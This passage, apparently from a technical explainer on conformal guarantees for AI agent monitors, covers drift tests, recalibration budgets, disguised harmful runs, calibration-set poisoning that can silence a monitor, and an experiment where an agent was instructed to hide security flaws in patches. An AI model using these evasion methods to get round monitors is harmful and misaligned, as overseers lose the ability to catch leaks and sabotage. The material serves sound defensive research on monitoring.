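The update requires labels for which runs were benign. Reviewers can identify the false alarms, and the operator can treat unflagged runs as benign if harm is rare. But if the operator counts every alarm as an error, the update holds the rate of all alarms at 1%, not just false ones. If 5% of runs became harmful for a long period, the monitor would then miss at least four-fifths of the harmful runs.

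The bound also permits stretches with many false alarms. Suppose customers assign very easy tasks for 10,000 runs, and every run scores too low to trigger an alarm. The cutoff climbs from 1% to 51%. When ordinary work returns, the monitor flags about half of it at first, and roughly 65 of the next 200 benign runs trigger false alarms. Over the whole period, the false alarm rate is only 0.6%. A larger step size would end the bad stretch sooner but make the cutoff fluctuate more in normal times.

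The long-run bound still holds with a small calibration set, but the monitor works only intermittently. With 50 calibration runs, the smallest possible p-value is 2%, so no run can trigger an alarm while the cutoff is below that. To average a 1% false alarm rate, the monitor has to be unable to raise an alarm about half the time.

### A drift bound for tool-using agents

*ToolChain-CRC* (Opoku and Banahene, 2026) applies weighted calibration to whole agent runs. The system combines the risk scores for each step into one score and accepts the run if that score is low enough. Otherwise it intervenes, for example by repeating a search or asking a human. The guarantee limits the share of all runs that the system accepts even though they failed, rather than the false alarm rate.

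To deal with drift, the system gives more weight to calibration runs with features similar to those of current runs. With probability at least 1 − δ, the share of accepted failures is then at most

α + L × W,

where W is the Wasserstein distance between the features of current runs and those of the weighted calibration runs, meaning the average distance the features must move to turn one distribution into the other. L is a constant that converts this distance into risk.

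Opoku and Banahene assume that the risk can't change by more than L × W, and their theorem adds that amount to the limit as the drift term. The assumption fails if a tool starts returning wrong answers in a way that the features don't record, because W is then zero while the risk rises. They acknowledge this and describe the bound as a reporting tool rather than a certificate.

In practice, the method estimates L from earlier runs and replaces W with the distance between average features, which is at most W and may be far smaller. Suppose a tenth of the tool calls in every run used to fail, but now every call fails in a tenth of the runs and none fails in the rest. The average failure rate is still 10%, so the estimated drift is zero.

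In one test, the estimated drift margin after a shift had a median of 67.5 percentage points, compared with a target of 8%. The resulting guarantee, that accepted failures make up at most about 75% of runs, is of little use. The observed share of accepted failures was 0.3% of runs, but the system had intervened in 97.7% of runs.

The most realistic test used an agent with no language model that searched public passages and sometimes called a counting tool. After the shift, accepted failures made up 5.5% of runs, compared with 22.9% for a version with fixed calibration. The system intervened in 86.4% of runs, which was mostly justified because retrieval failed in 91.4% of them. It accepted the remaining 13.6% of runs, but about 40% of those had failed.

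The theorem also requires a lot of data. It subtracts √(ln(m/δ) / 2n_eff) from the target, where m is the number of candidate thresholds and n_eff is the effective sample size. With 100 candidates and 95% confidence, the subtracted term is larger than an 8% target unless the effective sample size is at least 594, and larger than a 1% target unless it is at least about 38,000. The agent test had an effective sample size of about 321, too small for the theorem to support its 8% target with more than three candidate thresholds.

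### Betting against exchangeability

A conformal martingale tests whether a stream of runs is still exchangeable. The operator ranks each new run among all earlier ones, breaking ties at random, to get a p-value. If the runs are exchangeable, the p-values are independent and uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, as the section on anomaly detection explained. In that case, a gambler who starts with $1 and bets on the next p-value at fair odds can't expect to make money.

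Hennhöfer and colleagues describe a simple bet called the power martingale. With its parameter set to 0.5, each p-value multiplies the gambler's wealth by 0.5/√p. A p-value of 0.25 leaves the wealth unchanged, 0.01 multiplies it by 5, and 1 halves it. Four runs with p-values of 0.01, 0.04, 0.09 and 0.01 would turn $1 into $104.

If the runs are exchangeable, the chance that the wealth ever reaches 1/α is at most α, by Ville's inequality. α is the limit on the drift test's false alarm probability and is separate from the monitor's limit. If α is 1%, the operator declares drift when the wealth reaches $100.

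This bound doesn't hold if the operator ranks every run against the same fixed calibration set. An unlucky set makes the p-values slightly too low or too high on average, and a good gambler will eventually profit from that even if nothing has changed. The operator therefore has to add each run to the set after ranking it. All traffic can be used for this, without confirming each run, because the test only checks whether the stream has changed.

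A gambler also loses money while the runs remain exchangeable. After 100 such runs, the power martingale's $1 has typically shrunk to less than a millionth of a cent, and the gambler has to win back that loss before the test can respond to a later change. One remedy, the Shiryaev–Roberts procedure, in effect starts a new gambler at every run and adds up their winnings. It reacts faster, but it guarantees only a minimum average time between false drift alarms. *WATCH* (Prinster, Han and colleagues, 2025) set that minimum to 20,000 cases in its experiments, which would permit two or three false drift alarms a day at the company's volume.

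### What a drift alarm justifies

A drift alarm is evidence that the runs are no longer exchangeable. The operator should stop claiming the old false alarm guarantee, look for the cause and start collecting fresh benign runs. The drift alarm doesn't show that false alarms have become more common, or that the monitor's recent alarms were false. Hennhöfer and colleagues deliberately leave the decision to recalibrate out of their software's drift tests.

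Prinster and colleagues show that a harmless change can set off an ordinary martingale test. They trained a model to predict medical spending, then shifted the test population toward people whose spending was easier to predict. Errors became rarer, but the test still raised an alarm.

WATCH runs two martingales. The first tracks only the inputs. When it detects a change, the system starts estimating likelihood-ratio weights and feeds weighted p-values to the second. If the weights account for the change, the second martingale stays low. If both raise an alarm, the inputs have probably shifted too far for reweighting. If only the second rises, the relation between inputs and outcomes has probably changed.

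For the company, the inputs would be task features and the outcome would be the monitor's score. Growth in web browsing should affect only the first martingale, while a model update that raises scores on familiar tasks should affect the second. But the false alarm bound assumes the estimated weights are correct, so a poor estimate can also set off the second martingale.

In three tests where the relation itself changed, WATCH took an average of 116 to 190 cases to raise an alarm, while a method that tracked prediction errors directly took 537 to 803. Ordinary martingales were about as fast as the weighted ones, so the weighting didn't noticeably delay detection. The experiments used small neural networks on tabular and image data, not language models.

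The first four versions of the WATCH paper omitted a condition from the main theorem. The condition is that each new case may depend on which values came before it, but not on their order. Without it, the weighted p-values can each be valid but not independent of one another, and Ville's inequality then no longer applies. The practical version of WATCH satisfies the condition, so the correction didn't change the experimental results.

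### Why a quiet test proves little

A drift test can miss a shift that matters a great deal to the operator. Suppose 3% of benign runs now score above a threshold set for a 1% false alarm rate, while scores below the threshold keep their old distribution. The power martingale described above would typically shrink by about 14% per run, so it would probably never raise an alarm. It shrinks because the increases from a few very low p-values don't make up for the decreases from ordinary ones.

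A bet designed for this change would work much better. It would multiply the wealth by 3 when p is at most 1% and by 0.98 otherwise. It would still take about 350 runs on average to reach $100. The company sees that many in ten minutes, but a team whose agent completes ten runs a day would wait five weeks.

No single betting strategy is good at detecting every change, so drift may be present even when the test has not raised an alarm. A test of all traffic can also miss a large change that affects only one customer with little traffic. The test covers only past traffic, so it offers no assurance about future model updates.

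### A budget for repeated recalibration

The company's reviewers clear about 500 false alarms a day, but these runs can't serve as a new calibration set because they all scored above the old threshold. The company has to draw a random sample from all current runs and have people confirm which ones are benign. If reviewers can confirm 50 benign runs a day, it takes six days to collect the 299 needed to keep the false alarm rate at or below 1% with 95% confidence. After a drift alarm, the sample should come from runs after the alarm, because the runs that triggered it had unusual scores and earlier ones may predate the change.

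As calculated earlier, twelve monthly recalibrations at 95% confidence have a 46% chance of producing at least one threshold whose false alarm rate exceeds the budget. To keep that chance within 5%, the company can allow each recalibration a failure probability of 5%/12, which raises the minimum from 299 benign runs to 546.

If the company doesn't know how often it will recalibrate, it can allow the k-th recalibration a failure probability of 5%/(k(k + 1)), so that the total never exceeds 5%. The first recalibration then needs at least 368 runs and the twelfth needs 801. The false alarm probability of a drift test should also be divided among its restarts, because restarting a test every month with a 1% false alarm probability each time allows up to a 12% chance of a false drift alarm during the year.

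The company should set its recalibration rule in advance, for example to recalibrate once a month and after every model update or drift alarm. If it recalibrates whenever the threshold seems inconvenient, and keeps the new threshold only when the alarm count looks right, it is tuning the threshold again and the guarantee no longer holds.

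## Guarantees when traffic is adversarial

An adversary can cause a distribution shift on purpose and adjust it to the monitor. The effect on a guarantee depends on which runs the adversary changes. Disguising harmful runs does not affect the false alarm bound but can reduce the detection rate to zero. Changing benign runs, for instance by planting text on web pages that customers' agents read, can invalidate the false alarm bound. An adversary who gets runs into the calibration set can move the threshold for everyone.

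### Harmful runs in disguise

Suppose the company's monitor has a 5% false alarm budget, and attackers find a disguise that makes harmful runs score like typical benign ones. The monitor then catches about 5% of the harmful runs, no more than if it flagged 5% of all runs at random. If the disguised runs always score below the threshold, it catches none.

Calibrating on harmful runs, as in the flight-test example, bounds the rate of missed detections only if new attacks resemble the known ones. Even then, an attacker can make many attempts and needs only one to succeed. If each attempt independently has a 5% chance of escaping detection, the chance that at least one of 20 escapes is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%.

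*Robust Conformal Intrusion Detection via Traffic-Aware Calibration and Attack-Orbit Invariance* (Li, 2026) tested this kind of bound against adversaries of different strengths. Li fine-tuned language models to sort network traffic records into five classes. The system outputs every class it can't rule out, and Li calibrated it so that this set contains the true class 95% of the time. Omitting an attack's true class corresponds to a missed detection.

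On one benchmark, random changes to features that attackers control, such as packet counts and durations, reduced the share of prediction sets containing the true class from 95% to 39%. Recalibrating on records with the same kind of random changes restored it to 95%, but the sets then contained an average of 4.2 of the five classes, which made them nearly uninformative.

The recalibrated threshold also failed against an adversary who could query the model's score and use it to choose changes. The share of sets that contained the true class fell 7.5 percentage points below the target for one model and 19 points below it for another.

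Li proposes scoring only features that the attacker can't change, directly or indirectly. If attackers control the packet count, the packet rate must be excluded too, because it is calculated from the count. The score is then the same with and without the attack, so the original guarantee holds exactly, however much the attacker knows. None of 180 attack attempts changed the remaining features, but accuracy was 7 to 14 points lower than with the full set. Removing only the features that attackers control directly left a gap of 0.5 to 1 point between coverage with and without the attack.

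An agent monitor has few features of this kind. The company could score a run by the age of the customer's account or the permissions the agent holds. But most of the evidence of a leak is in the agent's commands and messages, which an attacker influences.

### Benign runs that change

Some adversaries want false alarms, either to overload the reviewers or to stop someone else's agent. Suppose an adversary controls web pages that 5% of the company's benign runs visit, and can make those runs score above the threshold. With a 1% budget, the false alarm rate can then rise to 6%, or 3,000 needless reviews a day instead of 500. It can't rise further only because the adversary can't affect the other runs. An adversary who could alter every benign run could make them all trigger alarms, so any distribution-free bound requires some limit on how much the adversary can change.

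Honest users can also change benign traffic by reacting to the monitor. Suppose it blocks 1% of benign first attempts, every blocked user rephrases the request and tries again, and each retry has a 50% chance of being blocked. Every 100 tasks then produce, on average, two retries and two false alarms, so the false alarm rate over all runs is 2/102, or nearly 2%. The original 1% bound still covers first attempts, because the monitor has not yet influenced them. An operator who wants to limit blocks per task, rather than per run, has to include retries in the calibration data.

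### Intruders in the calibration set

Calibration data can contain runs that don't belong there, because reviewers overlooked a few harmful ones or because an adversary planted them. The effect on the false alarm rate depends on how these runs score. Suppose the company has 100 calibration runs and uses the fifth-highest score as its threshold. If ten of the runs don't belong and have very low scores, the threshold is the fifth highest of the 90 genuine scores. The average false alarm rate then rises only from 5/101 (4.95%) to 5/91 (5.5%).

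Intruders with very high scores do far more damage. Four of them would take the top four places, making the threshold the highest of the 96 genuine scores and lowering the false alarm rate to 1/97. With a fifth, the threshold would be an intruder's score. The detection rates below come from the earlier bell-curve simulation.

| Intruders among the 100 runs | Average false alarm rate | Detection at that false alarm rate |
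|---|---|---|
| None | 4.95% | 64% |
| 10 with very low scores | 5.5% | 66% |
| 2 with very high scores | 3.0% | 55% |
| 4 with very high scores | 1.0% | 38% |
| 5 with scores that no run can exceed | 0% | 0% |

Disabling a monitor takes r high-scoring intruders in the calibration set. Since r is about αn, a lower false alarm budget α reduces the number needed. With 999 calibration runs and a budget of 0.1%, one intruder is enough. The false alarm guarantee doesn't reveal the problem, because a monitor that never raises an alarm satisfies it.

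Low-scoring intruders matter more for the high-confidence guarantee because it has a smaller margin. With a 5% false alarm budget and a threshold at the second-highest score from 100 runs, having ten intruders among those runs raises the chance that the false alarm rate exceeds the budget from 3.7% to 5.7%, just over the 5% chance that the company allowed.

An operator can correct for these by counting only the minimum number of clean runs. *LLmFPCA-detect* (2025), a method for finding unusual periods in a series of texts, allows for up to b anomalies among its n reference cases by changing the p-value's denominator from n + 1 to n − b + 1. With 100 runs and b = 10, the company's threshold moves from the fifth-highest score to the fourth-highest, and the average false alarm rate is at most 4/91, or 4.4%. The operator has to assume a value for b because the true number of anomalous runs is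 unknown.

### Cleaning the calibration set

Accidental contamination usually keeps the false alarm rate within its limit, because harmful runs that reviewers missed still tend to score higher than benign ones. Bashari, Sesia and Romano (2025), in *Robust Conformal Outlier Detection under Contaminated Reference Data*, proved that the false alarm rate stays within α if, on average, more than a share α of the missed harmful runs score above the threshold. *Conformal calibration and look-elsewhere effect in anomaly detection for new-physics searches* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion for particle physics, where the reference data may contain traces of the signal physicists are looking for.

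Outliers in the calibration data also reduce detection. Bashari and colleagues tested six image datasets with a 1% limit on false alarms and made 5% of the calibration examples outliers. The false alarm rate fell to 0.4%, and a clean calibration set would have nearly doubled the number of outliers the detector caught.

The obvious fix, deleting the highest scores, also removes genuine benign examples, and in these tests it raised the false alarm rate to 3.6%. *Safe Urban Traffic Control via Uncertainty-Aware Conformal Prediction and World-Model Reinforcement Learning* (2026) deletes the top 2% of calibration scores and bounds the resulting false alarm rate by α plus the deleted share plus the contaminated share. If α is 1% and up to 2% of the data are contaminated, the bound is 5%.

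Bashari and colleagues instead had the 50 highest-scoring examples labeled by hand and removed only the real outliers. The false alarm rate was then 0.8%, and the detector caught 79% more outliers than it did with the contaminated set. Labeling 50 randomly chosen examples was useless, because a 1% limit on false alarms requires at least 99 clean examples.

Labeling can't remove every planted run, however. A customer could submit many harmless tasks that look suspicious, and reviewers would correctly label them benign. These unrepresentative runs would raise the threshold just as harmful ones would. The company can limit the damage by accepting at most one calibration run from each customer, which also helps keep the examples independent.

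### Certified defenses against poisoning

*Provably Reliable Conformal Prediction Sets in the Presence of Data Poisoning* (Scholten and Günnemann, 2024) limits the influence of each calibration example. It divides the calibration set into parts, sets a threshold on each part and combines the verdicts by voting. Adding or deleting one example can then affect only one vote.

They tested the method on image classification, with 1,000 calibration images split into 22 parts. For more than 93% of the prediction sets, they proved that four poisoned images could not remove a label, and for more than 87%, that 15 could not add one. In a monitor, removing the label "benign" would cause a false alarm, and adding it would suppress an alarm. Each part needs enough benign runs to set its own threshold. With a 1% false alarm budget, that means at least 99 runs per part, or 2,178 for 22 parts.

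The proof that voting keeps the error rate within α has a gap because it treats the votes as independent, although they all judge the same input. Suppose the company used the rule with a 10% limit and 22 parts of 49 runs each. The monitor would raise an alarm when at least five parts voted for one. By the beta distribution described earlier, its false alarm rate would average about 13%. In the image tests, however, the error rate was 9.8%, within the 10% limit.

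A monitor with a fixed scorer and a single threshold has a simpler certificate, because replacing k calibration scores changes the number of calibration scores at or above a new run's score by at most k. With 1,000 calibration runs and a 10% false alarm budget, an adversary who replaces four calibration scores can change the verdict on only about 0.8% of benign runs.

This count doesn't help if the adversary poisons the training data, because one training example can affect every score. Scholten and Günnemann handle that case by training 100 classifiers on separate parts of the data and counting their votes. With four poisoned training images, their guarantee that no label would disappear covered only about 34% of the prediction sets. The average false alarm bound still holds when the training data is poisoned, because the operator calibrates whatever scorer the training produces. It can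 fail, though, if the adversary knows the calibration runs and can make the scorer treat them differently from new ones.

### Calibrating against the worst permitted change

Robust conformal methods replace exchangeability of the runs that the monitor sees with a weaker assumption. The original benign runs must be exchangeable with the calibration runs, but an adversary may then alter each new one within a fixed limit. Let B(x) be the set of all versions of a run x that the limit permits. *Efficient Robust Conformal Prediction via Lipschitz-Bounded Networks* (2025) uses the term "conservative score" for a bound on the score over this set. To control false alarms, the operator needs the highest score:

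s̄(x) = max of s(x′) over all x′ in B(x).

The threshold is the r-th largest conservative score in the calibration set, and new runs get their ordinary scores. An altered benign run can't score higher than the conservative score of its original, and that score exceeds the threshold with probability at most α. The false alarm bound therefore holds for every permitted change, even if the adversary knows the scorer and the threshold.

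The higher threshold detects fewer harmful runs. In the bell-curve simulation, if the permitted changes can raise any score by one standard deviation, the threshold for a 5% budget rises from about 1.65 to 2.65, and detection falls from 64% to 26%. If attackers can also lower the scores of harmful runs by one standard deviation, detection falls to 5%, which is no better than chance.

Finding the highest score in B(x) is difficult when the scorer is a large neural network. Gendler and colleagues avoided the search in 2022 with randomized smoothing, which averages the score over many copies of the input with random noise added. A small change to the input hardly affects this average, so the operator can cover all permitted changes by moving the threshold a fixed distance. *Provably Robust Conformal Prediction with Improved Efficiency* (2024) explains that stronger noise makes the average less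 sensitive to changes, which allows a smaller margin. But stronger noise also hides more of the information the scorer needs.

*Verifiably Robust Conformal Prediction* (2024) reports that later work found this method's formal guarantee invalid. The corrected version often gives trivial prediction sets, which rule out nothing. For a monitor, the equivalent would be a threshold too high for any run to reach.

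Smoothing also takes a lot of computation. Certifying a single input can take 2,000 passes through the model (Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski, 2026, *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?*). For the company's 50,000 daily runs, that would be 100 million passes a day.

A cheaper approach, from *One Sample is Enough to Make Conformal Prediction Robust* (2025), adds noise to each input only once. Zargarbashi and colleagues extend it to other kinds of error, including false alarms. The operator calibrates on noisy versions of the benign examples and uses a stricter budget,

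α′ = Φ(Φ⁻¹(α) − ρ/σ),

where ρ is the size of the largest permitted change, σ is the standard deviation of the noise, and Φ(z) is the probability that a standard bell-curve variable falls below z. The monitor must draw fresh noise for every new input after the adversary has chosen the change. If the permitted change is as large as σ, a 1% budget becomes 0.044%. This requires about 2,270 benign examples instead of 99.

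### The problem of measuring changes to text

The formula for α′ suits images, where the size of a change is a distance between pixel values. Text has no equally natural measure. Zargarbashi and colleagues counted inserted tokens, the words or pieces of words that a language model reads, and tested a classifier that sorts news stories into four topics. They recorded how often a smoothing certificate could prove that no permitted insertion would change the topic:

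| Insertions permitted | Stories certified, full method | Stories certified, cheap method |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 98.5% | 100.0% |
| 1 | 89.3% | 70.7% |
| 3 | 61.8% | 23.9% |
| 5 | 14.6% | 4.5% |

The cheap method replaces the full certificate with a single extra pass through the model, and may wrongly approve up to 5% of inputs.

An adversary can change a web page or a prompt by much more than five insertions. The number of edits is also a poor measure of how much the meaning changes, because adding the word "not" can reverse an instruction, while a complete paraphrase can preserve its meaning. A limit wide enough to include paraphrases would probably include texts with almost any score, and the threshold would then be too high to catch anything. An operator can use these methods where the adversary's edits are actually limited, for example when an outside party can fill in only one short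 field of a form.

### Guarantees for any sequence

Conformal decision theory, which Lekeufack and colleagues introduced in 2024, extends the idea behind adaptive conformal inference from prediction to decisions. Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, apply it to AI agents. The system has a setting λ that makes it more cautious as it rises. After each decision, the operator observes a loss ℓ between 0 and 1 and updates the setting:

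new λ = λ + η(ℓ − α),

where η is the step size and α is now the target for the average loss. The method requires the system to be "eventually safe", which in this application means that losses stop once λ reaches some level λ_safe. After T decisions, the average loss is at most

α + ((λ_safe − λ₀)/η + 1) / T,

where λ₀ is the starting value. As with adaptive conformal inference, the proof adds up the updates. Here λ can't rise more than one step beyond λ_safe, which limits how far the total loss can get ahead of αT. The bound holds for any sequence of situations, even one that an adversary chooses while watching the system.

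Overman and Bayati tested their system on 300 real software problems. For each, an agent running on Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote three patches, with different amounts of work. For about half the problems, the researchers told it to hide a security flaw in the most thorough patch. Ten calls to a weaker model, Claude Haiku 4.5, rated every patch. The system then subtracted a penalty from each patch's value and chose the patch with the highest result. The penalty was λ times the total difference between the patch's ratings and those of the simplest patch. The simplest patch never contained a planted flaw, so choosing it was always safe.

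| Rule | Flawed patches chosen | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| Always the simplest patch | 0.0% | 12.0% |
| Target of 5% | 5.0% | 14.3% |
| Target of 10% | 9.7% | 15.3% |
| Target of 20% | 17.0% | 17.7% |
| No oversight | 55.0% | 29.0% |

The system met its targets but solved far fewer problems than the agent without oversight. With a 5% target, it solved only 2.3 percentage points more of the problems than always choosing the simplest patch, while the agent without oversight solved 17 points more. In another test, the share of problems with a planted flaw jumped from 20% to 80% partway through, and the rate of flawed choices stayed within about two points of the target. However, the flaws in these tests appeared at random, so the agent did not time them in response to λ. The system also learned after every choice whether the patch was flawed, which a real operator often wouldn't know.

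### Learning from a few labels

Skalse, Pona and colleagues (2026), in *Online Conformal Prediction Beyond Feedback*, developed a method for operators who seldom learn the right answer. For each prompt, the system either outputs a set of possible labels or asks a human for the true label, and it never finds out whether the sets it output were correct. With T prompts and m candidate thresholds, the expected share of correct sets is at least

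β − (2√(ln m) + 1) / T^(1/3),

where the operator chooses β. Each request for a label counts as an error, and on average the system makes one for a share 1/T^(1/3) of the prompts.

The researchers tested the new method on WildGuardMix, a collection of ordinary prompts and adversarial rewrites. A small classifier, trained only on the ordinary prompts, labeled each prompt as safe or as one of 13 risk categories. Its accuracy fell from 78.5% on ordinary prompts to 59.1% on rewritten ones. With β = 75% and 64 thresholds, the method's sets included the correct label for 72.1% of the rewritten prompts and contained three of the 14 labels on average. Adaptive conformal inference achieved the same coverage with somewhat smaller sets, but it used the label of every prompt, while the new method used only about 5% of the labels.

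The guarantee is much weaker than these results. For the 6,404 rewritten prompts, the formula guarantees only about 48% coverage at β = 75%. Bringing the guaranteed level within one percentage point of β would take about 131 million prompts, or seven years of the company's traffic. The guarantee also combines errors on safe and harmful prompts. If one prompt in 10,000 were harmful, a monitor that labeled every prompt safe would be correct 99.99% of the time.

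The method also assumes that the adversary fixes the whole sequence of prompts in advance. The adversary may know the classifier and the algorithm but can't react to what the system does. Someone who rephrases a request after a block violates this assumption, and so does an attacker who waits for the monitor to become less strict.

### When an opponent chooses the timing

As with adaptive conformal inference, a guarantee on the long-run average allows bursts of errors after a quiet period, and an adversary can create such a period on purpose. Suppose an operator uses conformal decision theory to limit harmful actions to 1%, and an adversary does nothing for 10,000 decisions. Each harmless decision lowers λ by 0.01η, so λ falls by 100η. The adversary can then succeed about 101 times in a row before λ returns to its starting level, and the rate of harmful actions over the whole period is still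 1.0%.

The version in the software experiment avoids this by never letting λ fall below zero, so a quiet period can't make room for unlimited losses later. The argument for the average bound then applies to any stretch of consecutive decisions, and the total loss over a stretch of length L is at most αL + λ_safe/η + 1. If λ_safe is ten times the step size η and α is 1%, no 100 consecutive decisions can include more than 12 harmful ones. An operator who wants protection against bursts should therefore set such a floor, although λ_safe is rarely known in advance.

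Even this limit applies only to harm that the operator discovers. If the company discovers only half of its password leaks, the controller counts the other half as safe decisions, and the true rate can be twice the target. Overman and Bayati show that random errors in the feedback largely cancel out, but undiscovered leaks always make the measured rate too low.

Serious harm can also occur when the average is small. At 50,000 runs a day, a limit of 0.01% permits five leaks a day, and one leak of the wrong password could do more damage than thousands of others. Overman and Bayati acknowledge that their method is poorly suited to very rare catastrophes and recommend monitoring individual actions as well. A long-run average is more useful for false alarms, because each does about the same harm and reviewers see every one. But an adversary who can trigger false alarms may still concentrate them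 on a day when reviewers are already overloaded.
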